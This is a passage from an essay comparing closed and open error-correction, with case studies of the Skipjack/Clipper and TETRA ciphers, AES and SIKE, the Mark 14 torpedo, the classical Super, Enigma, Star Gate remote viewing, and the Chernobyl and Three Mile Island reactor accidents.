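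So far the government cryptographers have been right. Alich, Askeland and colleagues studied TEA3 in depth in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* and could not break it, but they found another oddity. The 80-bit key register behaves like two 40-bit registers in a row, so its contents repeat after about 2^40 steps, whereas a better design could have run for 2^80. This would have allowed an attack on about three quarters of all keys if the public starting value had at least 32 bits, but it has only 29.

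So TEA3 escaped this attack by three bits. It is unclear whether its designers knew that. Trying every key is still impractical. *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA* (Tezcan and Leander, 2025) estimates that it would take a year on 1.36 million high-end graphics cards.

### Skipjack and Clipper

Skipjack is the best counterexample to Schneier's claim. The NSA designed it in the 1980s, with an 80-bit key and 32 rounds, and in 1993 the government announced that the Clipper chip would use it. Clipper was meant to give the public strong encryption while letting police with a warrant listen in, using government-held copies of the keys. One objection, Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, was that nobody had a reason to trust an unpublished cipher that the NSA had designed in secret.

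The government responded by showing Skipjack to five outside experts, including Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. They reported in July 1993 that Skipjack faced no significant risk from a shortcut attack and that its strength did not depend on keeping its design secret. If they were right, Skipjack met Kerckhoffs's principle even though it was classified.

The NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher in June 1998. Biham and Shamir attacked a 16-round version within a day, and within months they and Alex Biryukov had attacked 31 of its 32 rounds. Their method reverses the usual approach of differential cryptanalysis. They looked for a difference between two messages that the cipher can never turn into a certain other difference, then ruled out every key that would imply it had. The 31-round attack is only slightly faster than trying all the keys, and it does not extend to the full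 cipher. A 2002 paper claimed to break all 32 rounds, but its author co-wrote a 2009 paper stating that no such attack was known.

One spare round is a small safety margin, and designers who publish their ciphers usually leave more. The NSA may have understood Skipjack well enough to know that 32 rounds would suffice, or it may have been lucky. NIST has since withdrawn Skipjack because 80-bit keys are now too short, but we can infer little from this about the quality of the design.

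The system around the cipher was much weaker. Every Clipper chip had to send an extra block of data with each encrypted message. The block contained an encrypted copy of the key, for the police, and a 16-bit checksum to show that the block was genuine. The receiving chip would not decrypt the message if the checksum was wrong. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed how to get a false block past this check. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 will pass. Finding one took roughly 40 minutes on a prototype card that could test a block in about 38 milliseconds. The sender could then use the NSA's cipher while giving the police a useless key.

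Blaze's attack is too slow for a phone call but would work for email. Blaze, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, did not need to know how Skipjack worked, because he could use the chip to test whether a block was acceptable. The flaw did not affect users' privacy, but it damaged the feature the government cared about most. The five experts had reported only on the cipher, and the NSA presumably put its best people on it too.

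### Open designs: AES and SIKE

The obvious comparison for Skipjack is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES. NIST asked for designs in 1997 and received 15 valid ones from around the world. Cryptographers attacked them in public for about three years. They broke one, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, and made it the standard in 2001. The best attack known on the full cipher with a 128-bit key, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key, too small a gain to matter in practice.

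SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys that was supposed to resist quantum computers, did less well. It rests on an idea that two mathematicians published in 2011. NIST considered it in another public competition from 2017 and kept it as a candidate in July 2022. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, at a Belgian university, posted an attack that found a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

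The attack relied on extra information that SIKE's users have to send each other, and on a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani published in 1997. Both were available to everyone from the start. Many cryptographers studied SIKE during those eleven years, but few knew this part of geometry, so if one missed the attack, the others were very likely to miss it too. The NSA needed only about two years to notice the fault in SHA-0, which shows that a large open community can be slower than a closed group even when it is trying hard.

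But SIKE was still a candidate that almost nobody depended on, while TEA1 was already protecting pipelines and railways when outsiders first saw it. The open competition therefore caught a serious error before it could harm users, which matters more to them than how many years it took. ETSI (2023) gave the same reason for deciding to publish all its TETRA ciphers, that scrutiny can uncover flaws before a design is in wide use.

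### Skill, numbers and openness

Whether Schneier is right depends on what counts as a flaw. If an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds counts, then AES is flawed too, since the 2011 attack works on all its rounds. If only practical breaks count, Skipjack, TEA2 and TEA3 have survived disclosure, and so has Cocks's secret version of RSA. TEA2's survival is weaker evidence of security than AES's, because far fewer people have tried to break it. Schneier's claim is better supported for whole systems, since Clipper and TETRA both had serious flaws outside their ciphers, and insiders had apparently missed them.

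Among ciphers that nobody weakened on purpose, the skill of the designers and reviewers explains the results better than openness does. The NSA's cipher held up and Mikron's was badly broken, although both were secret. The NSA has also designed ciphers for publication, such as SPECK in 2013, and outsiders have not broken the full version of SPECK either. Publication alone doesn't make a bad design secure. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier 2015) discusses a published protocol for smart electricity meters whose home-made cryptography failed completely. Its encryption and authentication relied on the same key, so one attack defeated both.

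A few experts can therefore replace many outsiders when the task is narrow and they are among the best in the world at it, as happened with Skipjack. They are less reliable when the error may lie anywhere in a large system, because finding it may require a different kind of person, and publishing is the easiest way to reach that person. Publishing works only if somebody looks, as the clock flaw in TETRA shows. The group's skill doesn't help users when the group has decided to weaken the product without telling them.

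ETSI's designers now borrow from the open community. TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, which ETSI at first meant to keep secret, are all built around Rijndael, the cipher that became AES. Schneier (1999) had recommended reusing trusted components because no team can properly analyse a completely new system by itself. TEA7 is weak because of the small step its designers put before Rijndael to shorten the key.

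## Secret weapons and intelligence work: does testing replace criticism?

A cipher can be weak for 25 years without its users noticing, because anyone who breaks it has good reason to keep quiet. Weapons seem different, since somebody eventually fires them. Defenders of closed research can argue that a secret group needs few critics if any flaw in its product will soon show in public. That argument depends on how soon the real test comes and how clearly the result reveals the mistake. Both varied greatly among an American torpedo, the first design for a hydrogen bomb, a German cipher machine and a psychic spying programme.

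### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14, which cost about $10,000, was the newest American submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. Cox (2017), the head of the Navy's history office, writes in his history *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Navy never fired a production model at a real target before the war. The most secret part was the Mark 6 exploder, which was supposed to go off either when the torpedo hit a ship or when it passed underneath and sensed the ship's magnetic field. An explosion underneath can break a ship's keel.

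The Navy had tried this exploder on live targets only twice, both times in 1926, according to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*. One torpedo sank an old submarine, and the other passed under it without exploding. This result is almost worthless. If an exploder works with probability p, the chance of exactly one success in two tries is

$$2p(1-p),$$

which is 18% for an exploder that works nine times in ten and also 18% for one that works one time in ten.

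Secrecy made the torpedo's defects harder to find. *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, from the Council of American Ambassadors, reports that submarines did not receive the exploder until the summer of 1941, and that at first only the commanding officer and the torpedo officer were allowed to know how it worked. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office, admits that security measures hid defects "from those who made the regulations". Saving money did at least as much harm. Crews practised with liquid-filled heads so that the torpedoes would float and could be reused, and they set them to run safely beneath the target ship.

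The torpedo had three serious faults, and each one made the next harder to see.

| Fault | What happened | Why it stayed hidden | What the Navy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth control | Ran about 10 feet too deep | The recorder used in trials had the same error | Told the fleet in August 1942 |
| Magnetic exploder | Often went off too early | Torpedoes passed too far under ships for it to react | Ordered it switched off in June 1943 |
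| Contact exploder | Often failed on a square hit | Many torpedoes missed or blew up before they hit anything | Fixed it in September or October 1943 |

The depth fault is the most instructive. The torpedo judged its depth from water pressure, and designers had moved the sensor to a place near the tail where it did not respond properly. The instrument that recorded depth during trials also took its reading at a bad spot and erred in the same way, so the two always agreed. In the model of waiting times, they were two checkers with a correlation of 1. Firing through a net gave an independent measurement, but nets drift in a current, and when the nets disagreed with the recorder, the testing station believed the recorder. (Livermore's X-ray laser team at least had a rival with a different instrument.)

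In 1938 a destroyer command off California found that half its torpedoes failed in an exercise. Many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads, so they had hit the bottom. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling.

Soon after the war began, captains noticed that something was wrong with their torpedoes. On 24 December 1941 the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and missed with all of them. The Bureau blamed the captains, and the Navy relieved several of them of command. By the time Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood tested the torpedoes by having submarines fire them into nets in the summer of 1942, the Navy's submarines had used over 800, about a year's production, with little result.

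Correcting the depth did not obviously solve the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a torpedo works only if it runs at the right depth, does not explode early, and does explode on impact, and that each happens independently 30% of the time. Then 2.7% of well-aimed shots succeed. Fixing the depth perfectly raises this to 9%, so a captain still sees about nine failures in ten and may well conclude that the repair was useless. A test of a whole weapon may therefore be a poor guide to which part is broken.

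In April 1943 the captain of the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Cox writes that seven would have hit if they had not exploded too early. Nearly all the captains who suspected the magnetic exploder asked permission to disconnect it, and their superiors refused. Some disconnected it anyway, then reported their targets as larger than they were to justify using extra torpedoes. The refusal therefore distorted the evidence that the Bureau needed. Lockwood made his case partly with decoded Japanese messages about premature explosions, and the Pacific commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, had the device switched off on 24 June.

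Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who commanded submarines elsewhere in the Pacific and had helped invent the magnetic exploder, kept using it for some time after that. The Submarine Review quotes his diary from the day he gave up: "We are licked." Christie had stayed loyal to the exploder through a year and a half of failures at sea, which fits Kantrowitz's description of a cherished error.

In July 1943 Lieutenant Commander Daspit of the submarine Tinosa fired eleven duds under almost perfect conditions, according to Defense Media Network. Lockwood then had crews fire live torpedoes at an underwater cliff, recover the duds and drop dummy warheads from a height. They found that square hits, which captains tried hardest to get, were the most likely to fail because the impact jammed the firing pin. Captains aimed for glancing hits until a better part was ready. NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference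 site, dates the final repair to September 1943, while HistoryNet says submarines went 22 months without good torpedoes, until October.

The crews knew within weeks that the torpedoes were failing, and the Japanese could see it too. The Bureau could hardly have published the design of a secret exploder in the 1930s, but it needed only a few live shots and more trust in sailors who already had access. Twenty live torpedoes at $10,000 each would have cost $200,000 plus the target ships, while the 800 that submarines fired before the net tests cost about $8 million.

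Secrecy did not prevent the Japanese navy from testing. Its Type 93 torpedo ran on compressed oxygen, which other navies had given up as too dangerous, and its torpedomen were so secretive that most of a ship's crew did not know what was in the tank. But the Japanese spent more than ten years developing the torpedo, learned from several accidental explosions, and fired many of the torpedoes at real ships. It was reliable and had a much longer range than any American torpedo. In 1940 an informant gave the US naval attaché in Tokyo an accurate description of it. The Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because it did not believe the Japanese could be ahead.

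### The classical Super

Nobody could test the first hydrogen bomb design, the "classical Super", by firing it, because nobody had built one. It would have used an atomic bomb to start a fusion reaction in heavy hydrogen. Teller suggested a hydrogen bomb in 1942, and his group's calculations from 1944 to 1946 seemed to show that one of the design's two main problems was reasonably well under control. In 1950, two of his colleagues at Los Alamos showed that the calculations were wrong.

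Hans Bethe's *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* is the fullest insider's account. Bethe had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war. He wrote most of the article in 1954, "in some anger" over attacks on Oppenheimer, and the government took decades to declassify it. He recalled that the computers of the 1940s could not handle realistic calculations, so Los Alamos made simplified ones, knew that they were unreliable, and planned better ones for when faster machines arrived.

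In January 1950, before anyone had done better calculations, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician, then set out on his own initiative to check the design without a fast computer. He and his assistant Cornelius Everett soon found that the bomb would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen very scarce in nature and expensive to make. That summer Ulam and Fermi found further difficulties.

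Time's *The Work of Many Men* reports Teller's account, in which the laboratory set up the problem on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and Ulam set out to do the same job by hand because people feared the machine would be too slow. Ulam's work sounds more like part of the programme here than in Bethe's version, but the two accounts are compatible and both credit him. The machine's results were also unfavourable to the design, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026).

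Bethe did not blame Teller for the mistake itself, but he wrote that people at Los Alamos blamed Teller for leading the country into an "adventurous program" on calculations that Teller must have known were very incomplete. Bethe had reasons to see it this way, since he had hoped to prove that hydrogen bombs were impossible and was happy when Ulam's result pointed in that direction. But his main technical claim does not depend on his motives, because Teller himself had no solution by the end of 1950 and was proposing complicated schemes to save the design. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a quite different design, which worked.

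A closed community therefore found a very large error by itself, four years after making it and before building a bomb around it. It could probably have found it sooner. Bethe blamed the delay on a lack of computers and staff, and the theoretical division had shrunk from over thirty scientists to eight in 1946. But Ulam and Everett needed a few months at most and no fast computer, and about half of the division's work between 1946 and 1949 was already on hydrogen bombs. Truman's order probably explains the timing, since a doubtful calculation suddenly mattered a great deal.

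Testing would not have caught the mistake. Much of the laboratory spent the year up to spring 1951 preparing a fusion experiment for Greenhouse, a series of nuclear tests in the Pacific. The experiment succeeded, but it dealt with the other half of the problem. Most people at Los Alamos had come to regard the experiment as irrelevant because the half Ulam had examined seemed to have no solution. Some had also asked whether a hydrogen bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or the ocean. Nobody could risk testing that, so the physicist Emil Konopinski had to rule it out by calculation.

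Los Alamos had advantages that many closed groups lack. Ulam needed only pencil, paper and time, and nobody had to approve the check. A government advisory committee chaired by Oppenheimer had doubted the design from the start, so influential people were ready to believe a bad result. Publishing the calculations was never a realistic option during an arms race, but the secret had already leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, had known about the Super before he left Los Alamos. In a secret 1952 history quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe argued that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". Fuchs could have passed on the mistake but not Ulam's correction, so in this case the American government had good reason to be glad the correction stayed secret.

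### The German reviews of Enigma

The German armed forces got plenty of feedback about their main cipher machine, Enigma, but misread it. Polish codebreakers first broke Enigma in the 1930s, and the British read German air force messages almost every day from 1940. By November 1944 they were breaking 77% of air force traffic. *Delusions of Intelligence*, by the historian Ratcliff, describes how German experts investigated the machine's security many times during the war and cleared it every time.

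The experts noticed the losses but explained them in other ways. When the British used decoded messages to help find and sink the battleship Bismarck, the Germans blamed loose talk and secret agents. When convoys steered around waiting submarines, and again when German submarine losses rose, they blamed British radar and other detection devices (Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* gives these examples from Ratcliff's book). According to another review of the book, in The Washington Times (2006), the investigators in each inquiry thought the enemy could read Enigma only by capturing the current key settings.

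These explanations were plausible, since Britain did have spies and good radar. It also took care to make explanations other than codebreaking believable. A commander could act on a decoded message only if a second source, such as a prisoner's statement, could explain how Britain knew. Reports often credited the information to an imaginary agent called Boniface.

A little probability shows how well this worked. Someone who weighs a loss as evidence against the cipher should update the odds that the enemy has broken it by the rule

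$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{loss if broken})}{P(\text{loss if safe})}.$$

Suppose a German officer initially puts the odds that the cipher is broken at 1 to 1,000. If each suspicious loss is three times as likely with a broken cipher as with a secure one, and the losses are independent, then after seven losses the officer should think a break more likely than not. If radar and spies explain the losses nearly as well, so that each loss is only 1.2 times as likely with a broken cipher, the officer should still put the chance of a break below 4% after twenty losses. British cover stories pushed this ratio towards 1 by offering other explanations for the losses.

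The other problem was the starting odds, and the Germans had less excuse for those. Enigma's manufacturer advertised more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter. Miller, whose paper calculates the number of key settings, thinks the size of this number explains much of the German trust in the machine. But the number of keys matters only if the enemy has to try them all. A puzzle in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, yet newspaper readers solve such puzzles. The British codebreakers at Bletchley Park looked for shortcuts. For instance, German services often sent the same text word for word in several keys, so solving one message could reveal the text of the others.

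Germany had codebreakers who could have found this out. They had considerable success early in the war against British, French, American and Soviet codes. But the German agencies competed with each other and grew less willing to share even basic information, according to Publishers Weekly's summary of Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*. Ratcliff considers the way the agencies were organised more important than any technical flaw in Enigma. At Bletchley Park, by contrast, a mostly civilian staff constantly questioned the security of British ciphers as well as German ones.

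The Germans had more room to be open about Enigma than it seems. They could not publish their messages in wartime, but by their own account they had prepared for the possibility that the enemy would capture a machine. They would therefore have risked little before the war by giving one to independent mathematicians, along with some realistic practice traffic. During the war, they could have sent a false meeting place for submarines in Enigma alone and watched whether the Allies turned up. The British rule about second sources might have defeated that test, but it would still have been better evidence than another review of the number of possible keys.

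The belief survived the war. In 1967 a Polish book revealed that Polish codebreakers had solved Enigma, and former German officers called this "wishful thinking". Heinz Bonatz, who had led the German navy's codebreaking service, insisted in 1970 that the Allies could not have read the cipher regularly, because they would surely have boasted about it. The British government did not admit the truth until 1974, and its secrecy had allowed Bonatz to remain mistaken for almost thirty years after the war.

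### Star Gate

The German navy had to explain its losses at sea, but the US government's psychic researchers rarely had such a clear failure to explain. From 1972 to 1995 the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and other organisations paid for work on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a place or object that one has never seen. The last programme was called Star Gate, a name now often used for all of them. UC Davis' *'Psychic Spying' Research Produces Credible Evidence* puts the cost of the basic research at $20 million.

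In the early remote viewing experiments, one person drove to a randomly chosen place while the "viewer" stayed behind and described it. A judge then compared the descriptions with the possible places. Mumford, Rose and Goslin (1995), in *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing*, list some of the faults. The length of the drive could give the viewer a clue. A judge who had matched a place to one description might avoid using it for another, so the matches were not independent, though the statistics assumed they were.

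Later experiments used photographs from *National Geographic*. A judge who did not know the answer saw the viewer's description and five pictures, and ranked them from 1, the best match, to 5. By luck alone the right picture would get an average rank of 3, and the researchers measured success by

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{3-\text{average rank}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

An average rank of 2.72 gives an effect size of about 0.2, which social scientists call small. Over 100 sessions, that is roughly two standard errors from chance, enough to count as significant in most journals. But the calculation only tests whether the result was luck. If some unnoticed clue gave the judge the right picture in one session out of seven, and the judge guessed in the rest, the average rank would also be about 2.7.

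In 1995, at the request of Congress, the CIA asked an outside research organisation to evaluate the work. The two main reviewers were Jessica Utts, a statistician who had written favourably about such research, and Ray Hyman, a sceptical psychologist. Both thought that the early experiments were flawed, but that the last ten were much better and their results were not a statistical fluke. Hyman admitted that he could not say what was wrong with the later experiments.

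Utts and Hyman drew different conclusions. Utts (1996), in *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, concluded that psychic ability was "well established" by the standards of any other science, because laboratories around the world had found effects of similar size. Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, replied that similar averages can have different causes. In open laboratories, for example, viewers had succeeded with video clips and failed with still pictures, while one of the secret experiments found the opposite. Hyman also noted that, as far as he knew, the programme's director was the only judge in every experiment that used free descriptions. Utts agreed that other judges should be able to get the same results.

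Hyman has the stronger argument. An unexplained result from one laboratory, with the same judge, viewers and pictures, is a reason for somebody else to repeat the experiment, but it is weak support for a claim that would overturn much of physics. Secrecy had made such repetition impossible. Hyman counted only ten adequate experiments in more than twenty years, and almost none of the reports had gone through peer review until the last year or so.

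In the 1980s an outside panel from the National Research Council found little or no support for remote viewing, but it reviewed only unclassified research up to 1986, according to the American Institutes for Research's *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995). The government then paid for new experiments designed to answer the panel's criticisms and classified those as well.

The intelligence agencies could also have found out by checking whether the viewers helped. Officers who received the reports told Mumford and colleagues that the viewers sometimes got the general background right but did not supply the specific facts they needed. No one had used the information to guide an operation. Utts pointed to a few striking successes, including a viewer's detailed description of a microwave generator, but these are hard to interpret without a count of the failures. Since nobody acted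 on the reports, no operation failed because of them, and the programme could continue for years without an embarrassing result.

Openness was realistic here, much more so than for the torpedo or the bomb. The agencies could have kept the names of their foreign targets secret and published the laboratory work, which involved magazine photographs. Any university psychology department could have repeated it. Such open work would have been close to the cheap unclassified research that Kantrowitz recommended.

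### Open groups also fail without feedback

A defender of secrecy could reply, with some justification, that these groups failed because they lacked good feedback, which openness would not have supplied. According to the Bureau of Ordnance's history, even the unrepaired Mark 14 outperformed British and German torpedoes that attracted less criticism. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a 2024 book by Dermot Turing reports that both sides in the war used ciphers that they knew, or should have known, the enemy could break. Intelligence judgements may go untested until a government has acted on them, as happened with the 2002 US estimate of Iraqi weapons. But all these organisations worked in secret, so we can't tell from their failures how much openness would have helped.

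Psychic research is a better comparison, because university laboratories studied much the same thing in public. Hyman describes more than a century of this public research, in which each generation of researchers presented evidence as decisive and the next generation dropped it. One of a famous pair of subjects from the 1880s later confessed that they had tricked the investigators.

Still, the open researchers found some specific mistakes fairly quickly. In the first ganzfeld experiments, where a relaxed subject with little sensory input tries to receive a picture, the researchers used a single set of targets. About four years after the experiments began, Hyman and a few parapsychologists realised that using only one set could give the answer away by ordinary means. Honorton's team then designed a new version to remove such flaws. When Hyman asked for the data from that version, one of its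 authors, Daryl Bem, gave him much of it. Hyman found that subjects had scored above chance only on pictures that had appeared earlier in the experiment. He took this as a sign of a flaw, while Bem thought it might be another peculiarity of psychic ability. A team in Edinburgh then took the suspected weaknesses into account when designing its own replication.

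## When the error is known but not passed on: the Chernobyl reactor

The Edinburgh team could plan around other researchers' suspected mistakes because it had read about them. The operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor had no such warning on 26 April 1986, although physicists had measured a dangerous fault in that reactor more than two years earlier. The process seems to have failed at the last two of the four steps from error to correction, which are repairing the fault and telling the people who depended on the reactor.

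### How a shutdown could raise the power

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. Graphite slowed the neutrons, and water running through the core carried away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, it absorbed fewer, so the power could rise and boil still more water. Engineers call this the positive void effect because they refer to steam bubbles as voids.

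To slow the reaction, operators lowered absorbing rods into the core from above. Most rods had 4.5 metres of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was raised, the graphite kept water out of the space it left, so moving the rod had a larger effect on the reaction. But the core was 7 metres high, and a fully raised rod left about 1.25 metres of water below its graphite. An emergency shutdown, or scram, sent all the rods down. The graphite on each fully raised rod first moved into the bottom of the core and displaced the water there. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, the power in that part of the core could rise before the absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to descend fully.

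A rod that was already well down had no water left to push out. The danger therefore depended on how many rods were fully raised, which operators could judge only indirectly, from the operating reactivity margin. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, the margin is essentially the number of standard control rods that would absorb as many neutrons as the rods still in the core. In INSAG-7, the IAEA's 1992 report on the accident, a Soviet commission gives later calculations of what a scram would do. With a margin of 30 rods, a scram strongly suppressed the reaction. With 15, it did little in the first six seconds, and with 7 it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

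### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

The commission also traced the history of the fault. On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first large RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. But by May 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the reactor, wanted a second, faster shutdown system to counter the void effect. Nobody built one until after the Chernobyl accident. The operators of other RBMK plants did not learn the real cause of the Leningrad accident, and the staff at Chernobyl knew nothing of it.

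In November and December 1983 physicists started up two new reactors, Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl 4. When they tested the rods, they saw reactivity rise as rods left their top position. Reactivity measures how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that a scram after a drop to half power might add reactivity, and that closer analysis would probably reveal "other dangerous situations". It proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting how many rods operators could fully raise.

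NIKIET, the institute that designed the reactor, wrote its own letter on 2 February 1984. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published a translation. Its introduction credits the letter to Ignalina's operators, but NIKIET's deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov, signed it. Cherkashov described the effect as "a known phenomenon", listed several possible redesigns and proposed that operators fully raise no more than 150 rods (Chernobyl 4 had 211). Some of the addresses were post-box numbers, which Soviet organisations used to hide their identity, but the mailing list also included the directors of four power stations, among them Viktor Brukhanov of Chernobyl.

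Neither the redesign nor the limit was introduced. INSAG, the group of advisers who wrote the IAEA report, concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The commission calculated that even the limit would have let operators run the reactor with a margin of only three to five rods, which was well inside the dangerous range.

Chernobyl's operators were required to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15 rods. But their instructions treated the margin as a way of keeping the power even across a very large core. The computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin and stood about 50 metres from the control desk. Nobody had told the operators that pressing the emergency button could be dangerous when the margin was low.

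On the night of the accident, the operators were testing whether a turbine slowing down after a blackout could briefly power the cooling pumps. This test should have been done before the reactor went into service in December 1983. The power unexpectedly fell almost to zero, and the operators raised control rods to bring it back to 200 megawatts, about 6% of full power. That left a margin of eight rods, a figure that engineers calculated only after the accident. The test began at 01:23:04, and the reactor was steady for about half a minute. At 01:23:40 the engineer at the controls pressed the emergency button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms signalled a rapid rise in power, and within a few more seconds the reactor was destroyed.

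The scram may not have started the surge. Nuclear Engineering International describes another explanation, in which water began to boil at the bottom of the core as the pumps slowed, and the steam caused the surge. INSAG did not choose between the two explanations. In its view, it was bad enough that the fault could have caused the accident and that people had known about it for so long.

### How the secret misled open science

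Soviet insiders suspected the rods almost at once. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led an RBMK safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the rods and the void effect, not the operators. He repeated this to the country's leaders on 9 May. Later that month, a group of experts at the Ministry of Power also listed the rods' design among the causes. But at two meetings in June, a government council chaired by Aleksandrov attributed the accident solely to staff mistakes.

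In August more than 500 experts from 62 countries went to Vienna to hear the Soviet account. Before the meeting, analysts cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* noted that Moscow seemed to accept that the void effect had contributed to the accident. The Soviet delegation disclosed some of what it knew but did not mention the flaw in the rods.

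INSAG wrote up the meeting in a week. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, praised the "frank and open presentation" and named the operators' errors and violations as the major factors in the accident. Six years later, INSAG withdrew or changed several of the report's claims.

| INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|
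| Safety rules forbade running for long below 700 megawatts | There was no such rule |
| An operator's mistake made the power collapse | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have failed |
| An automatic shutdown that the operators had switched off "would have saved the reactor" | The rules let them switch it off, and it might have destroyed the reactor half a minute earlier |
| With so many rods raised, a scram was too weak | With so many rods raised, a scram could itself be destructive |

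The experts in Vienna thought an earlier scram would have prevented the disaster because nobody had told them that a scram could increase the reactor's power. But INSAG deserves some of the blame. It later admitted that its members had found the Soviet account plausible and had not tried to construct another, although they knew others were possible.

Outside analysts noticed fairly quickly that something was missing from the Soviet account, because the Soviet delegation's partial disclosure included data on rod positions and power distribution. When analysts used these data in late 1986, some found that the void effect alone could not easily explain so fast a surge, so they looked for another cause. According to INSAG, the first public suggestion that the rods had added to the surge apparently came from Western analyses. Outsiders needed months to work out what Volkov had written in five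 days. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1987.

INSAG-7 still faults the operators, who ran the reactor below the required margin and changed the test plan on the spot when they could not reach the intended power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test and went to prison for it, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG was still wrong. For instance, he said the slowing pumps had not helped to start the surge, since the automatic controls had coped and the power had not risen. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the Soviet commission also found no rise in power before somebody pressed the shutdown button.

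### Why nobody made the repair

Secrecy explains why the plants did not learn from Leningrad, but not why designers who knew about the rods left them alone. Cost was part of the reason. The designers had accepted a strong void effect to get as much energy as possible out of the fuel, and they avoided automatic shutdowns where they could because an RBMK supplied so much of the local grid's power. However, the cheapest precaution was to adjust the switches that stopped the rods at the top, so that every rod stayed at least 1.2 metres inside the core. This would probably have wasted some fuel, but it needed no new rods. The authorities announced it less than six weeks after the Chernobyl accident.

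Haste also played a part. In 1968 two ministries approved a gas-cooled reactor for Chernobyl. The next year they switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to get, even though the RBMK had ranked worst of three options on engineering and economic grounds. The regulator could do little to slow the process because until 1984 it belonged to the ministry in charge of the design.

The commission also blamed overconfidence, though it was not consistent about what the designers knew. In one passage they had realised "the full extent of the danger", and in another they had never calculated the consequences. The 1984 letter fits the second version better. Physicists measure reactivity in units of β, the share of neutrons that appear with a delay. Above 1β the reaction no longer has to wait for these neutrons, and the power can multiply within a fraction of a second. Cherkashov reported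 that a single manual rod had added at most 0.01β, and a group of 24 emergency rods 0.03β. These numbers look harmless, but nearly all the rods might start from the top. For 200 rods, two crude ways of scaling up his figures give

$$\frac{200}{24}\times 0.03\beta = 0.25\beta \quad\text{and}\quad 200\times 0.01\beta = 2\beta.$$

Neither is a proper prediction, because the rods affect each other and the result depends on where the power is concentrated. But the range includes 1β, and the void effect could add another 4β or 5β if the water boiled away. Cherkashov instead pointed out that nobody had seen the effect when all the rods went down together, since dozens of them were already partway in during normal operation. That was true, but it didn't show that a reactor in an abnormal state would be safe.

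So the designers had found the effect but had not realized how dangerous it was. Their second error was believing that the conditions for a disaster would never arise, and it went uncorrected until the accident. Pride may have been part of the reason, as Kantrowitz would expect of a cherished error, since senior designers kept insisting that the RBMK was extremely safe. But people also underestimate small effects when pride is not involved.

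### Three Mile Island

American reactor operators also missed warnings, although their system was much more open. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators saw the water level rise in one part of the system, thought there was too much water and turned down the emergency cooling, which badly damaged the core.

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio began in almost the same way. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, recounts that his reactor was at only 9% power and that his crew closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in 1979, found that both the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the government regulator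 had investigated the event. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core. A senior engineer at the company asked for clearer instructions to operators, but the request "fell between the cracks". An official at the regulator and an engineer at another power company also saw the problem. None of these warnings reached the plants that used Babcock & Wilcox reactors.

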